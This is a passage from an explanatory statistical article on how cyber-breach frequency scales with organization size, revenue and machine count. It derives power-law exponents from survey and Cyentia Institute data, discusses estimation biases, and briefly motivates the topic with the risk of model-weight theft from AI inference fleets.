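# How breach frequency scales with organization size and number of machines

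## What it means for breach risk to scale with size

A security breach is an incident in which someone gets into an organization's computers or data without permission. Larger organizations suffer more breaches than smaller ones because they have more machines to attack, more staff to trick and usually more worth stealing. It is harder to say how many more. An organization with 10,000 machines might suffer a hundred times as many breaches as one with 100, or ten times as many, or about the same number. An insurer needs to know which when it uses the records of small firms to price a policy for a large one. So does anyone who uses data on ordinary companies to estimate the risk to a collection of machines larger than most companies have ever run.

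Companies that serve AI models to the public have such collections. A trained model's weights are a file of learned numbers that, according to RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, "encode the core intelligence of an AI", and anyone who copies the file has the model. A replica is one running copy of the weights, on one machine or a group of machines, and an inference fleet is all the machines that run a trained model for its users. In *ExaServe*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran 3,072 replicas of a small model on 256 machines of a supercomputer. With a much larger model, each replica took up two machines, each holding about half the weights. *SkyLB* (Xia, Mao and colleagues, 2025) explains that commercial fleets also span regions, because providers want replicas near their users and do not want to depend on one region's supply of chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that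 no theft of model weights had been confirmed and publicly documented as of December 2025, so any estimate of how the risk grows with the fleet has to start from other kinds of breaches.

### The power law

The incident rate is the expected number of breaches per organization per year. It can exceed one, since an organization can suffer several breaches in a year. Write it as λ, and write N for the size measure, the quantity that stands for the organization's size: its machines, employees, revenue or sites. The usual way to relate the two is a power law:

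λ(N) = c × N^β

The constant c sets the general level of risk. The scaling exponent β sets how fast the rate grows with size. Dividing by N gives the rate per unit of size, for instance per machine:

λ(N) / N = c × N^(β−1)

If β is 1, breaches grow in proportion to size, so the rate per machine is the same for small and large organizations. If β is between 0 and 1, growth is sublinear, and a larger organization has more breaches in total but fewer per machine. If β is 0, the total number of breaches doesn't depend on size. If β is above 1, the risk per machine increases with size. For an organization that grows a hundredfold, the formula gives the following:

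| Scaling exponent β | Incident rate multiplies by | Rate per machine multiplies by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 1.2 | about 250 | about 2.5 |

A power law assumes that the factor by which breach frequency changes depends only on the ratio between two sizes, so growing from 100 machines to 10,000 has the same effect as growing from 10,000 to a million. This is a strong assumption, because an exponent that fits mid-sized firms may not fit very large ones.

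Researchers who study cities use the same formula. Oliveira (2020), in *More crime in cities?*, compared burglary and theft with population in 12 countries. Theft grew faster than population in 9 of the 11 countries with data on it. For burglary, Oliveira could not reject proportional growth in 7 of 10 countries. Two similar offences can therefore have different exponents in the same cities, so there is no reason to expect phishing, ransomware and trade secret theft to share one.

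Oliveira mainly criticizes the per-capita crime rate, which removes the effect of population only if β equals 1. Otherwise the rate still varies with population, which distorts comparisons. In Oliveira's data, about half of the ten most dangerous cities differ between a ranking by crime per head and one that adjusts properly for population. Ranking firms by incidents per thousand employees could mislead in the same way. With β below 1, large firms would do well even if their security were only average for their size.

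The exponent also depends on how size is measured. Suppose breaches grow in proportion to machines, but a firm's machines grow only as the 0.8 power of its revenue. Then β is 1 for machines and 0.8 for revenue. If two measures keep a fixed ratio, switching between them changes c but not β. On the supercomputer that Wang and colleagues used, each machine held 12 replicas of the small model, so counting replicas instead of machines would multiply N by 12 at every fleet size and give the same exponent.

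### Reading the exponent off two groups

Published figures often come as a rate for small organizations and a rate for large ones. That is enough for a rough value of β. Take the ratio of the two rates, in which c cancels, and compare it with the ratio of the two sizes on a logarithmic scale:

β = log(λ₂ / λ₁) / log(N₂ / N₁)

In an invented example, organizations with 100 machines have an incident rate of 0.02 a year, or one breach every fifty years. If organizations with 10,000 machines have a rate of 2.0, the rates and sizes both differ by a factor of 100, so β is 1. The rate per machine is then 0.0002 breaches a year at both sizes. If the larger organizations instead have a rate of 0.2, the rates differ by a factor of 10, so β is log 10 / log 100, or 0.5, using any base of logarithm. The rate per machine in the larger organizations is then 0.00002 breaches a year, a tenth of the rate in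 the smaller ones.

The calculation is most reliable when the two groups differ greatly in size. If the ratio of breach rates is wrong by a factor of two, because the samples are small or one group's breaches become known more often, β shifts by log 2 / log(N₂ / N₁). The shift is 0.15 if the groups differ a hundredfold in size. If they differ fourfold, it is 0.5, enough to make proportional growth (β = 1) look like square-root growth (β = 0.5).

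### Rates and probabilities

Many sources give no incident rate at all. They give the share of organizations that had at least one breach in a year, which estimates the annual incident probability. This cannot exceed one, however many breaches an organization suffers. If breaches arrive independently of one another at a steady rate λ, the chance of a year with none is exp(−λ), and so

annual incident probability = 1 − exp(−λ)

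When the rate is small, the two numbers are nearly equal. For example, a rate of 0.02 gives a probability of 1.98%. They differ more as the rate approaches one. The table continues the invented example and adds a third organization with a million machines.

| Machines | Rate if β = 1 | Probability if β = 1 | Rate if β = 0.5 | Probability if β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | 2% | 0.02 | 2% |
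| 10,000 | 2.0 | 86% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 200 | nearly 100% | 2.0 | 86% |

When β is 1, the rate rises a hundredfold from each row to the next, but the probability can't exceed 1. Using the probabilities from the first two rows in the two-group formula, in place of the rates, therefore gives an exponent of 0.82 instead of 1. The same mistake with the second and third rows gives 0.03, which wrongly suggests that size hardly matters. The error is smaller when β is 0.5, with the first two rows giving 0.48 and the last two 0.34. Estimating β from the share of firms with a breach therefore gives too low a value, especially where breaches are common.

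The remedy is to convert each share p to a rate, λ = −ln(1 − p), before taking the ratio. DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), a British government survey of 2,112 businesses, found that 42% of micro businesses, the smallest class, and 69% of large ones reported a breach or attack in the past year. The ratio of the shares is 1.6, but the corresponding rates are 0.54 and 1.17, which gives a ratio of 2.15 (own calculation). Both shares cover only breaches and attacks that firms noticed, and they include attacks that failed.

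Even the corrected figure is only a lower bound, because breaches do not occur independently at one steady rate, and some organizations have them repeatedly. Of the businesses in the survey that had any breach or attack, 19% had just one in the year and 29% had them at least weekly. The effect is clearer in the figures for cyber crime, a narrower category that leaves out most failed attempts. DSIT estimates that 19% of businesses were victims at least once, which the formula converts to 0.21 crimes per business per year. But the victims suffered 19 crimes each on average, with a median of three, so the mean over all businesses was about 0.19 × 19, or 3.6 (own calculation). If crimes had occurred independently and at that same rate in every business, 97% of businesses would have been victims.

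Phishing accounts for nearly all of this excess. Without phishing, 3% of businesses were victims of a cyber crime, with a mean of two crimes per victim. The formula then implies a rate of 0.03, and the actual rate is 0.06, which is twice as high instead of seventeen times. The share of firms affected is therefore a tolerable guide to the rate of rare, serious breaches but a poor one for common, minor breaches, where it also understates the effect of size if repeat incidents are more concentrated in large organizations than in small ones.

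Statisticians who model cyber risk for insurers keep the two quantities separate for this reason. *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025) treats whether a firm has any incident in a given year as a yes-or-no classification. Predicting the number of incidents is a separate and considerably harder task. The more useful quantity depends on the harm. An insurer that pays for every incident cares about the rate of incidents. The owner of a single secret, such as a set of model weights, cares more about the probability of having any incident, because later thefts would only take the same secret again.

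### Frequency and severity

Neither the rate nor the probability measures how bad a breach is. Insurance models have traditionally handled frequency, the number of incidents, separately from severity, the damage each one does, and *A stochastic SIR model for cyber contagion* (2026) describes early work on cyber risk as doing the same. Frequency and severity can each grow with size, with separate exponents. The two are easy to confuse because one of the earliest and most striking size effects in the breach literature concerns only severity.

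Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, studied 956 incidents, mostly in the United States between 2000 and 2008, in which organizations lost personal records such as credit card and social security numbers. They matched incidents to organization size for 269 universities and 105 listed companies, measuring size by number of employees for companies and by total population, including students, for universities. The largest losses, defined as the level that only one incident in a hundred exceeds, grew as size to the power 1.3, give or take 0.1. The abstract of the 2010 journal version, which has the same title, gives the same exponent.

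This 1.3 means that the worst breaches at an organization a hundred times larger expose about 400 times as many identities. It is not β, and it does not mean that such an organization suffers 400 times as many breaches. The data could not have yielded a frequency, because every organization in the catalogue had already lost records. Calculating a rate requires dividing incidents by the number of organizations that could have had one, including those that had none. The exponent also does not describe a typical breach. Maillart and Sornette found the spread of losses to be much the same for small and large organizations, apart from the upper limit, which rises with size. They infer that an organization, once compromised, is about as likely to lose a few records as a great many.

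In a later paper, *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, the same two researchers and a colleague supplied the missing denominator by including companies that had no breaches (Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette, 2015). They studied 4,950 companies listed on American stock exchanges, 400 of which had suffered 735 breaches between them, and measured company size by market value. They estimated that breach frequency grew as market value to the power 0.6 for companies worth between $100 million and $100 billion. The size of the largest breaches, defined as the level that one in ten exceeds, grew as market value to the power 0.66 and levelled off for companies worth more than $10 billion. This second exponent is about half the 1.3 in the earlier paper, but the two are hardly comparable because the size measure, the cut-off for a "large" loss and the set of organizations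 all changed.

If breach frequency and severity both follow power laws in company size, their exponents add to give the exponent for total losses. Both of the later estimates apply to companies worth $100 million and $10 billion. By those estimates, the larger company would suffer about 16 times as many breaches, and its largest breaches would be about 21 times as big. Multiplying the two gives about 330 times as many records lost for a hundredfold difference in size, or an exponent of 1.26 (own calculation, and a rough one, because an exponent for the largest breaches need not hold for the average breach). Total losses can therefore grow faster than company size even though the number of breaches grows more slowly than size.

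## How the exponent is estimated and what distorts it

To estimate β, a researcher collects incidents, attributes each one to an organization, looks up its size, chooses a denominator (the population of organizations that could have had an incident) and fits a model. Mistakes can happen at every step, but only some affect β. If a list of breaches misses half of the incidents at every organization size, the constant c in the power law comes out at half its true value and β is unaffected. If the list misses a larger share of incidents at small organizations than at large ones, β comes out too high.

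### From a list of incidents to a rate

Research on American breaches often starts with a public list kept by the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a California nonprofit. In *Hype and heavy tails*, Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016) call it the largest public dataset of its type. In September 2015 it held 4,571 breaches publicized since 2005. Each entry gives the date the breach became public and the organization's name, type and location. They don't mention a variable for the organization's size, so anyone estimating β has to find it elsewhere.

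Attributing a breach to an organization requires a rule for what counts as part of that organization. Researchers who study cities have a similar problem, and the boundaries they choose affect their exponents. *The statistical physics of Cities* (2019) describes a test that varied the population density and commuting levels used to draw city limits. Most quantities grew in proportion to population, but where growth was not proportional, the exponent fluctuated considerably from one definition to another. *Is this scaling nonlinear?* (2016) cites similar work in which nearly all the evidence for an exponent other than 1 disappeared when the boundaries changed. A company could be defined as a single legal entity or as a whole group under common ownership, and β may differ between the two.

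The size measure should reflect what attackers can reach. Oliveira notes that crime rates are usually calculated per resident, although visitors are also victims, and that some criminologists prefer to count the people present in an area. For a company, the number of staff may suit phishing, which targets people, and the number of internet-facing machines may suit attacks on exposed software.

To count the firms in the denominator, researchers can use a stock exchange's complete list for listed companies, but for private firms they must choose between a census and a commercial database, which can contain many more very small firms. The Cyentia Institute, a security research firm, faces this choice when it relates breaches to revenue. Doubling the number of the smallest firms in the denominator halves their estimated breach rate, which adds 0.1 to β in a comparison with firms a thousand times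 larger (own calculation).

### Fitting the model

Taking logarithms of the power law gives a straight line with slope β:

ln λ = ln c + β ln N

Most organizations have no breaches in a given year, and zero has no logarithm, so the exponent can't be estimated simply by fitting a line to the logarithm of breach count against the logarithm of size. The usual workaround is to add a constant before taking logarithms, but the estimate can depend heavily on the constant chosen. Osgood (2000), in *Poisson-Based Regression Analysis of Aggregate Crime Rates*, analyzed juvenile robbery arrests in 264 nonmetropolitan American counties, 52% of which had no such arrests in five years. The coefficient on log population was 0.75 when Osgood added 1 to every arrest rate, and 1.10 when the constant was 0.2.

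Poisson regression avoids the problem by taking the logarithm of the expected count instead of the observed one. It treats each organization's count as a random draw from a Poisson distribution, which results when events occur independently at a steady rate, and finds the values of c and β that make the observed counts most probable. Zero counts therefore contribute to the estimate. In Osgood's data, 46 of the 47 smallest counties had no arrests. Each zero is weak evidence about its own county, but together they help show how few arrests to expect in small counties.

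The regression can also convert counts into rates. To get breaches per machine, one adds ln N to the equation with what Osgood calls "a fixed coefficient of one":

ln λ = ln c + 1 × ln N

This sets β to 1, the assumption that Oliveira criticizes in per-capita crime rates, so the result cannot test whether growth is proportional. A regression can test this if it estimates the coefficient instead of fixing it at 1. Osgood estimated it at 1.72, with a standard error of 0.19, so robbery arrests grew faster than the number of juveniles. If a regression already divides by the number of machines but also includes ln N as a predictor, the coefficient on ln N is β − 1.

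Adding other predictors to the regression changes what β means. Osgood's estimate of 1.72 is for counties with the same poverty rate, unemployment and several other characteristics. A breach regression that includes security spending compares large and small firms that spend the same amount. If large firms spend more, and the spending reduces breaches, this β will be higher than one estimated from size alone. Which one to use depends on whether an organization's security spending will grow as it does.

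A free exponent always fits at least as well as a fixed one, so a better fit is weak evidence against proportional growth. *The statistical physics of Cities* describes a stricter analysis of 15 datasets, in which formal tests could not reject proportional growth in several cases where simple fits had suggested an exponent other than 1. Failing to reject proportional growth does not prove it, either. For theft in Canada and South Africa, Oliveira could not reject an exponent of 1, yet the proportional model did not fit the data.

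The power law itself may be wrong. *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (Awiszus, Knispel and colleagues, 2022) describes a more flexible model by Zeller and Scherer, in which the logarithm of the incident rate is the sum of a function of the firm's characteristics, such as size and industry, and a function of time. Each category of incident has its own two functions. If the first function is linear in log size, the power law holds and the slope is β.

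### Converting published coefficients

Some regressions use the natural logarithm of the incident rate but measure size in powers of ten:

ln λ = a + b log₁₀ N

Since log₁₀ N equals ln N divided by 2.303, **β = b / 2.303**, where b is the coefficient on log₁₀ N. For example, a coefficient of 1.15 gives β = 0.5, so the rate multiplies by e^1.15, or about 3.2, for each tenfold increase in size. Regressions on web-hosting providers need this conversion, and without it sublinear growth can look faster than proportional.

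Other studies record only whether an organization had a breach. Because the annual incident probability p is 1 − exp(−λ), the power law implies

ln(−ln(1 − p)) = ln c + β ln N

Statisticians call the left-hand side the complementary log-log link, and a regression that uses it estimates β directly from yes-or-no data. The more common logistic regression uses ln(p / (1 − p)) instead. Its slope is close to β when breaches are rare, but the gap grows with the breach rate. The slope is about 5% steeper than β at 0.1 breaches a year and 58% steeper at one a year (own calculation).

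### Over-dispersion

In a Poisson distribution, the variance equals the mean. Real counts usually vary more than this, which statisticians call over-dispersion. Osgood explains that this happens because the predictors never capture all the differences between cases and because one event can make another more likely. In an extreme example, a fifth of businesses in the British survey suffered an average of 19 cyber crimes each.

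Negative binomial regression allows for the extra variation by giving each organization its own random multiplier. The equation for ln λ stays the same, but the variance becomes λ + αλ², where α measures the unexplained differences. With a mean count of three, a Poisson distribution has 5.0% of cases with no events and 1.2% with eight or more. Osgood calculates that these shares rise to 20.8% and 8.8% when α is 0.75.

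Over-dispersion mainly affects how certain β appears to be. In Osgood's counties, Poisson regression gave an exponent of 1.50 with a standard error of 0.06, while negative binomial regression gave 1.72 with a standard error three times as large. The 95% confidence intervals are 1.38 to 1.62 and 1.35 to 2.09, respectively (own calculation). For breaches, an estimate of 0.8 would rule out proportional growth (β = 1) with a standard error of 0.06, but not with one of 0.18.

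Edwards and colleagues found that the number of breaches made public each day is over-dispersed, meaning that it varies more than a Poisson distribution predicts. They used the 2,253 breaches in the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse list that had a count of exposed records. A negative binomial distribution fitted the daily counts very well (P = 0.99), while a Poisson distribution fitted very poorly (P = 8 × 10⁻¹⁰). Their preferred explanation is that different organizations and attackers have different breach rates. They also suggest that firms may time announcements to limit press coverage, for instance by choosing Fridays.

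Fixed differences between organizations cannot be the whole explanation, because independent Poisson counts add up to another Poisson count even if their rates differ. The total rate must also vary from day to day, or the breaches must depend on one another. Timed announcements would have this effect, and so would the shared causes that Awiszus and colleagues model, such as the discovery of a flaw in widely used software. In their model, such a discovery raises many firms' rates at once, so those firms' incident counts are no longer independent. A regression that treats firms as independent will then overstate the precision of its estimates. The standard error of β depends on how much breach counts vary among organizations of the same size, which can't be measured from the daily totals.

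### Breaches that never become public

A breach reaches a public list only if someone notices it and someone discloses it. Suppose the chance of this grows with size as r × N^γ, where r is a constant. The rate in the list is the true rate times that chance:

observed rate = c × N^β × r × N^γ = (c × r) × N^(β+γ)

The regression therefore estimates β + γ, and more data of the same kind cannot separate the two. If, hypothetically, 1 in 20 breaches became public at organizations with 100 machines and 1 in 2 at organizations a thousand times larger, γ would be log 10 / log 1,000, or about 0.33. The table assumes a true β of 0.5 (own calculation).

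| Machines | True breaches per year | Share made public | Public breaches per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | 5% | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 0.063 | 11% | 0.0068 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 23% | 0.046 |
| 100,000 | 0.63 | 50% | 0.32 |

True breaches rise about 32-fold from the first row to the last, while publicly recorded breaches rise about 316-fold, which gives an observed exponent of 0.83. If β were 0.67, publicly recorded breaches would grow proportionally.

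The share of breaches made public cannot exceed 100%, so this distortion ends once every breach is made public. In the example, that happens at 800,000 machines, and above that size the observed exponent drops from 0.83 to the true 0.5. A curve that flattens among the largest organizations may therefore reflect complete reporting rather than a change in risk.

### How much reporting depends on size

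Estimates of overall under-reporting don't help much with γ. Edwards and colleagues cite surveys in which 60% to 89% of security incidents went unreported, but these were informal polls of security professionals. Even an accurate overall figure would only help estimate c, because γ depends on the difference between large and small organizations.

Wanamaker's *Profile of Canadian Businesses who Report Cybercrime to Police* uses a Canadian government survey of 10,794 businesses with at least ten employees about incidents in 2017. Among those that had an incident, 8.4% of small, 12.5% of medium and 15.0% of large businesses reported at least one to the police. If the typical large business had 20 to 100 times as many employees as the typical small one, γ would be between 0.13 and 0.19 (own calculation, using an assumed size ratio).

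That is probably too high as a value per incident, because a business with many incidents has more chances to report one. The share that reported every incident was 6.3% among small businesses and 7.6% among large ones, which implies a γ of only 0.04 to 0.06 on the same assumption. This estimate is too low, because a business with more incidents is less likely to report them all. Large businesses were also more likely to say they had resolved incidents internally (70% against 50% of small ones) or that the incidents were too minor to report (42% against 25%). Small businesses more often had not thought of calling the police.

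Reporting a breach to the police is not the same as making it public, however, and firms can't report incidents they haven't noticed. Insurance claims offer another check, because a firm that keeps a breach quiet may still claim for its cost. If claims follow the true rate, the ratio of claim frequency to publicly recorded frequency falls with size as N^(−γ). In the United States this ratio is much higher for small companies than for large ones, which suggests that γ is positive. If the ratio differed a hundredfold over a thousandfold range of revenue, γ would be 0.67, several times the value from the Canadian survey. The comparison would overstate γ if the small firms that buy insurance were unusually prone to incidents.

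Legal thresholds also make large organizations overrepresented in breach records. UNSW BusinessThink's *Data breach reporting crisis* summarizes a study that used Californian reports of breaches affecting more than 500 residents, so a firm that holds data on only 400 Californians could not appear in it. The study also found that reporting had slowed, with 65% of reports arriving within two quarters for breaches in early 2012 but within three for those in late 2021. Data for recent years are therefore incomplete, and if large firms take longer than small ones to investigate and report, β will be too low in the newest data.

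Large firms also have reasons not to disclose attacks. In *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber Attacks?*, Amir and Levi hypothesize that firms disclose mild attacks and withhold severe ones because investors cannot discover most attacks on their own. If the most severe attacks fall mainly on large firms, this behaviour lowers γ and could make it negative. On balance, the evidence suggests that public lists exaggerate β, but the exaggeration could be less than 0.1 or more than 0.5.

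### What notification laws changed

Laws that require disclosure should narrow the gap. California's breach notification law took effect in 2003, and every other state had one by 2018. But compliance among small firms was poor, at least in the early years. In a 2013 Ponemon Institute survey for an insurer, reported by IT Business Edge, only 33% of small and medium-sized businesses that had suffered a breach had notified the people affected, although 46 states required notification.

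Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, tested whether state breach notification laws changed the number of public breaches. They counted the breaches in the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse list for each state and year from 2005 to 2019 (765 observations). They then used Poisson regression to compare states before and after their laws, allowing for lasting differences between states and nationwide changes from year to year. Public breaches fell by about 4% after a law, which was not statistically significant. They call this a precisely estimated null, but their standard error is consistent with anything from a 24% fall to a 21% rise (own calculation).

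A null result is also hard to interpret, because a law that prevented some breaches and exposed others could leave the public count unchanged. Vaaler and Greenwood were more concerned about a spurious rise, because 14 states began publishing breach reports during the period, which made incidents there easier to find. Their result did not change when they excluded incidents that came from state attorneys general. They also cite Nieuwesteeg, who studied the same list for 2005 to 2012 and found that the laws increased the number of notifications, though the overall notification rate remained extremely low.

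The laws may still have affected γ, because they generally protect a state's residents wherever the breached company is based. A retailer with customers nationwide came under California's law in 2003, while a local firm in Alabama might have had no duty to report breaches until 2018. The early laws therefore covered large firms more fully than small ones, and γ may have been higher in the 2000s than it is now. This would also weaken the comparison between states, since a new law in its home state changed little for a large company that already had to comply with other states' laws.

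### Errors in measured size

Random errors in size bias β towards zero. Some organizations recorded as large are really smaller, and some recorded as small are really larger, so the difference in breach rates between the two groups shrinks. If log sizes and their errors both follow bell curves, the observed exponent is

β × (variance of true log size) / (variance of true log size + variance of the errors)

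If true sizes have a standard deviation of one power of ten and the errors in measuring them have a standard deviation of half a power of ten (a factor of about three), the observed exponent is 80% of the true one. A true exponent of 0.6 would then appear as 0.48 (own calculation).

Systematic errors can push estimates of β either way. An internet scan might find nearly all of a small firm's machines but miss a growing share as firms get larger. If the number found grows as the 0.8 power of the true number, a true exponent of 0.6 is estimated as 0.75. Size bands cause a similar error when the top band has no upper limit. For example, if firms with 250 or more employees have four times as many breaches as firms with ten, using 250 as the size of the larger firms gives a β of 0.43. If those firms actually average 1,000 employees, β is 0.30 (own calculation).

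### Subsidiaries booked to the parent

Suppose a group has 20 subsidiaries, each with 500 employees and an incident rate of 0.02 a year. If a database assigns all their breaches and all 10,000 employees to the parent, the parent has a rate of 0.4 a year. It has 20 times the employees of one subsidiary and 20 times the breaches, which implies an exponent of 1. If β were 0.5, a single integrated company of 10,000 employees would have a rate of only 0.09 (own calculation). Consolidated records therefore pull β towards 1 when large groups consist of many separately run firms, and the resulting exponent describes growth by acquisition better than growth of a single network.

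Inconsistent records distort the estimate more. If a dataset assigns breaches to the parent but keeps the subsidiaries in the denominator as small firms with no breaches, β comes out too high. It comes out too low if the breaches stay under the subsidiaries' names while the parent counts as one large firm without any.

### Samples of victims and non-victims

Studies that predict breaches from how organizations configure their internet-facing machines often collect victims and non-victims separately. A researcher might take 200 organizations from breach databases and 600 that appear in none of them. The researcher's choice of those numbers sets the share of victims at a quarter, so the sample can show which features distinguish victims but cannot give an incident rate for organizations of any size. Some of the 600 will also have had breaches that never became public.

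Such a sample can still give β if the non-victims are a random draw from all organizations and breaches are rare. The ratio of victims to non-victims then rises with size as N^β, so the researcher can estimate β but not c. If the researcher instead pairs each victim with a non-victim of the same size, the ratio is the same at every size, and the estimate of β is zero regardless of its true value. Picking internet addresses at random and looking up their owners biases the estimate downward. An organization with 1,000 addresses is ten times as likely to enter the sample as one with 100, so the ratio rises only as N^(β−1), and breach frequency that is proportional to size appears not to depend on size. If the size measure is the number of addresses, adding 1 to the estimate corrects the error.

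## Revenue and breach frequency

More breach data exist for revenue than for any other size measure, because business databases include revenue for private firms as well as publicly traded ones. The largest analysis is the Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency sponsored. It covers 2008 to 2024 and uses a database of more than 150,000 incidents from Zywave, an insurance data company. Zywave compiles the database from breach disclosures, company filings, lawsuits and freedom of information requests. The study counts ransomware, accidental disclosures, fraud and system failures as incidents, as well as intrusions. The 2025 edition is the institute's latest on how frequency varies with revenue, because the only later edition it lists, from 2026, examines the most costly 5% of incidents.

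### Incidents relative to the number of firms

Firms with less than $100 million in annual revenue account for the largest share of incidents, but they vastly outnumber larger firms. The Cyentia Institute therefore compares the number of incidents in each of six revenue tiers with the number of firms in that tier, using counts from the business data company Dun & Bradstreet. The table gives the results at the start and end of the series, which uses rolling 12-month windows from 2009 to 2024. The last column comes from a separate model in the same report.

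| Annual revenue | Relative incidents, start | Relative incidents, end | Relative probability of an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $10 million | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| $10 million to $100 million | 1.6 | 2.1 | 0.67 |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 17 | 7.2 | 0.80 |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 110 | 32 | 1.20 |
| $10 billion to $100 billion | 530 | 77 | 2.49 |
| Over $100 billion | 3,600 | 620 | 3.46 |

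The relative incidents cannot be incidents per firm, although the Cyentia Institute describes them that way when it writes that the top tier had 620 times more incidents than it has companies. About 3,000 incidents a quarter became public in 2024, or 12,000 a year. At 0.53 incidents per firm, the world could have at most 23,000 firms with revenue under $10 million (own calculation), and the United States alone has millions. The figures are probably ratios of shares:

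relative incidents = (tier's share of all incidents) / (tier's share of all firms)

In a calculation of this kind, the Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2020) found that the thousand largest American companies made up less than 0.08% of the country's firms but had 20% of the breaches in the database, 250 times their share of firms. If the 2025 figures were calculated the same way, a firm in the top tier has 620 times as many incidents as the average firm, and about 1,170 times as many as a firm in the lowest tier. Either reading of the 2025 figures gives the same β, because the ratio between two tiers doesn't change.

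The lowest and highest tiers are open-ended, so the typical revenue in each is hard to know. It is safer to compare the $10 million to $100 million tier with the $10 billion to $100 billion tier. If firms are spread similarly within the two, their typical revenues differ by a factor of 1,000, which gives (own calculation):

β at the start = log(530 / 1.6) / log 1,000 = 0.84

β at the end = log(77 / 2.1) / log 1,000 = 0.52

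Publicly recorded incidents rose less than proportionally with revenue at both dates, and the relationship was much weaker by 2024. Around 2009, a firm with a thousand times the revenue of another had about 330 times as many incidents. By 2024, such a firm had about 37 times as many.

A single exponent summarises these figures only roughly. At the start, the exponent between neighbouring tiers falls from 1.03 to 0.81 and then 0.68 as firms get larger. At the end, the values are 0.54, 0.65 and 0.38, with no steady trend. The exponent for the step into the top tier is higher, at 0.91 if revenue rises tenfold (own calculation). Few companies are that large, so a handful with many incidents could produce the jump.

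### Why the exponent fell

The top tier's figure dropped from 3,600 to 620, which can happen without the largest companies having fewer incidents because each figure is relative to the average firm. The average rose as the number of public incidents grew from about 450 a quarter in 2008 to 3,000 in 2024. If the total number of firms stayed the same, incidents per firm rose about 15-fold in the lowest tier and ninefold in the next, and hardly changed in the two highest (own calculation). The exponent fell mainly because smaller firms' recorded incident rates rose. The Cyentia Institute suggests that criminals may have turned to larger numbers of easier targets, but its data don't show the cause.

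Changes in reporting could also have lowered the exponent. To explain the whole fall, the share of incidents that become public would have had to grow by a factor nine times as large in the $10 million to $100 million tier as in the $10 billion to $100 billion tier (own calculation). If the share had tripled at the smaller firms and stayed constant at the larger ones, the underlying β would have fallen by 0.16 instead of 0.32.

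The figures for 2024 are also incomplete, and the Cyentia Institute warns that reporting delays can cause large swings in each tier's share of incidents. To check whether the apparent drop in late 2024 was real, it counted incidents found by Feedly, which monitors news and other online sources. There were more than 3,500 in the last quarter, enough to make up for the drop. This corrected the total but not the figures by revenue. The Feedly incidents had a median reported loss of $28.5 million, compared with $950,000 for 2024 incidents in the main database. The Cyentia Institute attributes much of this difference to the media's focus on major breaches. A dataset built from news coverage would therefore probably overrepresent large firms and give a higher exponent.

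### Probability among past victims

The last column of the table implies a much lower exponent. A firm in the $10 billion to $100 billion tier is 3.7 times as likely to have an incident in a given year as one in the $10 million to $100 million tier (own calculation):

β = log(2.49 / 0.67) / log 1,000 = 0.19

This model gives probabilities instead of rates, which explains only a small part of the difference from 0.52. The Cyentia Institute puts the probability for a typical organization at 9.3% in 2024. If that is the reference value, the two tiers have probabilities of 6.2% and 23%, and converting them to rates raises β only to 0.20 (own calculation).

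The denominator matters far more. The model includes only those already in the incident database, because the Cyentia Institute doesn't know how many organizations exist worldwide. The institute concedes that this "excludes some extremely secure or lucky firms" but argues that those prone to future incidents have probably had one before. The restriction removes most small firms from the denominator but few very large ones, which makes small firms look much riskier than they are.

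To see how much this matters, suppose a firm has the same annual incident probability p every year, independently of other years. Among similar firms that had at least one incident in a ten-year period, the annual probability is

p / (1 − (1 − p)^10)

For very small p, this is close to 1/10, because nearly every firm that enters the database has had exactly one incident in the ten years. It is about 10% whether a firm's annual chance of an incident is one in a thousand or one in ten thousand.

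The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2022) provides data to test this explanation. It used 77,000 incidents from 2012 to 2021 to calculate annual probabilities, first for all registered American firms and then for only the firms in its incident database. The table compares both sets of probabilities with the formula's predictions for past victims (own calculation).

| Annual revenue | All registered firms | Past victims, predicted | Past victims, published |
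|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million to $100 million | 0.46% | 10.2% | 11.53% |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 2.18% | 11.0% | 12.95% |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 6.56% | 13.3% | 17.04% |
| $10 billion to $100 billion | 14.20% | 18.1% | 21.93% |
| Over $100 billion | 29.30% | 30.2% | 29.33% |

Between the same two tiers, β is 0.50 for all registered firms and 0.09 for past victims. The formula predicts 0.08 for past victims, so the choice of denominator accounts for nearly all of the gap. In the top tier, the two published probabilities are almost identical, presumably because nearly every company of that size has had a public incident. In the middle tiers, the published figures are a few points above the prediction, as one would expect if some firms are more prone to incidents than others of the same size.

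The distortion weakens as the database covers more years, because more of the firms with low incident rates have had time to appear in it. With 17 years of data instead of ten, the same calculation gives an exponent of 0.13. This may partly explain why the exponent is higher in the 2025 edition (0.19) than in the 2022 edition (0.09).

The Cyentia Institute treats the probabilities from the two denominators as lower and upper bounds. It distrusts the count of all firms because some may not use information technology or may not be subject to disclosure rules. The first concern matters little for firms with more than $10 million in revenue, since nearly all of them depend on computers. A firm with no duty to disclose can still have incidents, so leaving it out of the denominator doesn't correct for reporting bias. The 2025 figure of 0.52 is therefore a better estimate of how publicly recorded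 incidents grow with revenue than 0.19, which describes only organizations that have had at least one incident.

The 2025 edition is also inconsistent about the trend in these probabilities. For companies with over $100 billion in revenue, the Cyentia Institute reports a fall of 50% in the key findings but a third in the main text. It also reports that the probability more than doubled for smaller firms, defined as those with revenue under $1 billion in one place and under $100 million in the other. The difference between a half and a third matters for an insurer of very large companies, but it would shift β by only about 0.03 in a comparison over a ten-thousandfold range of revenue (own calculation).

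### The Fortune 1000

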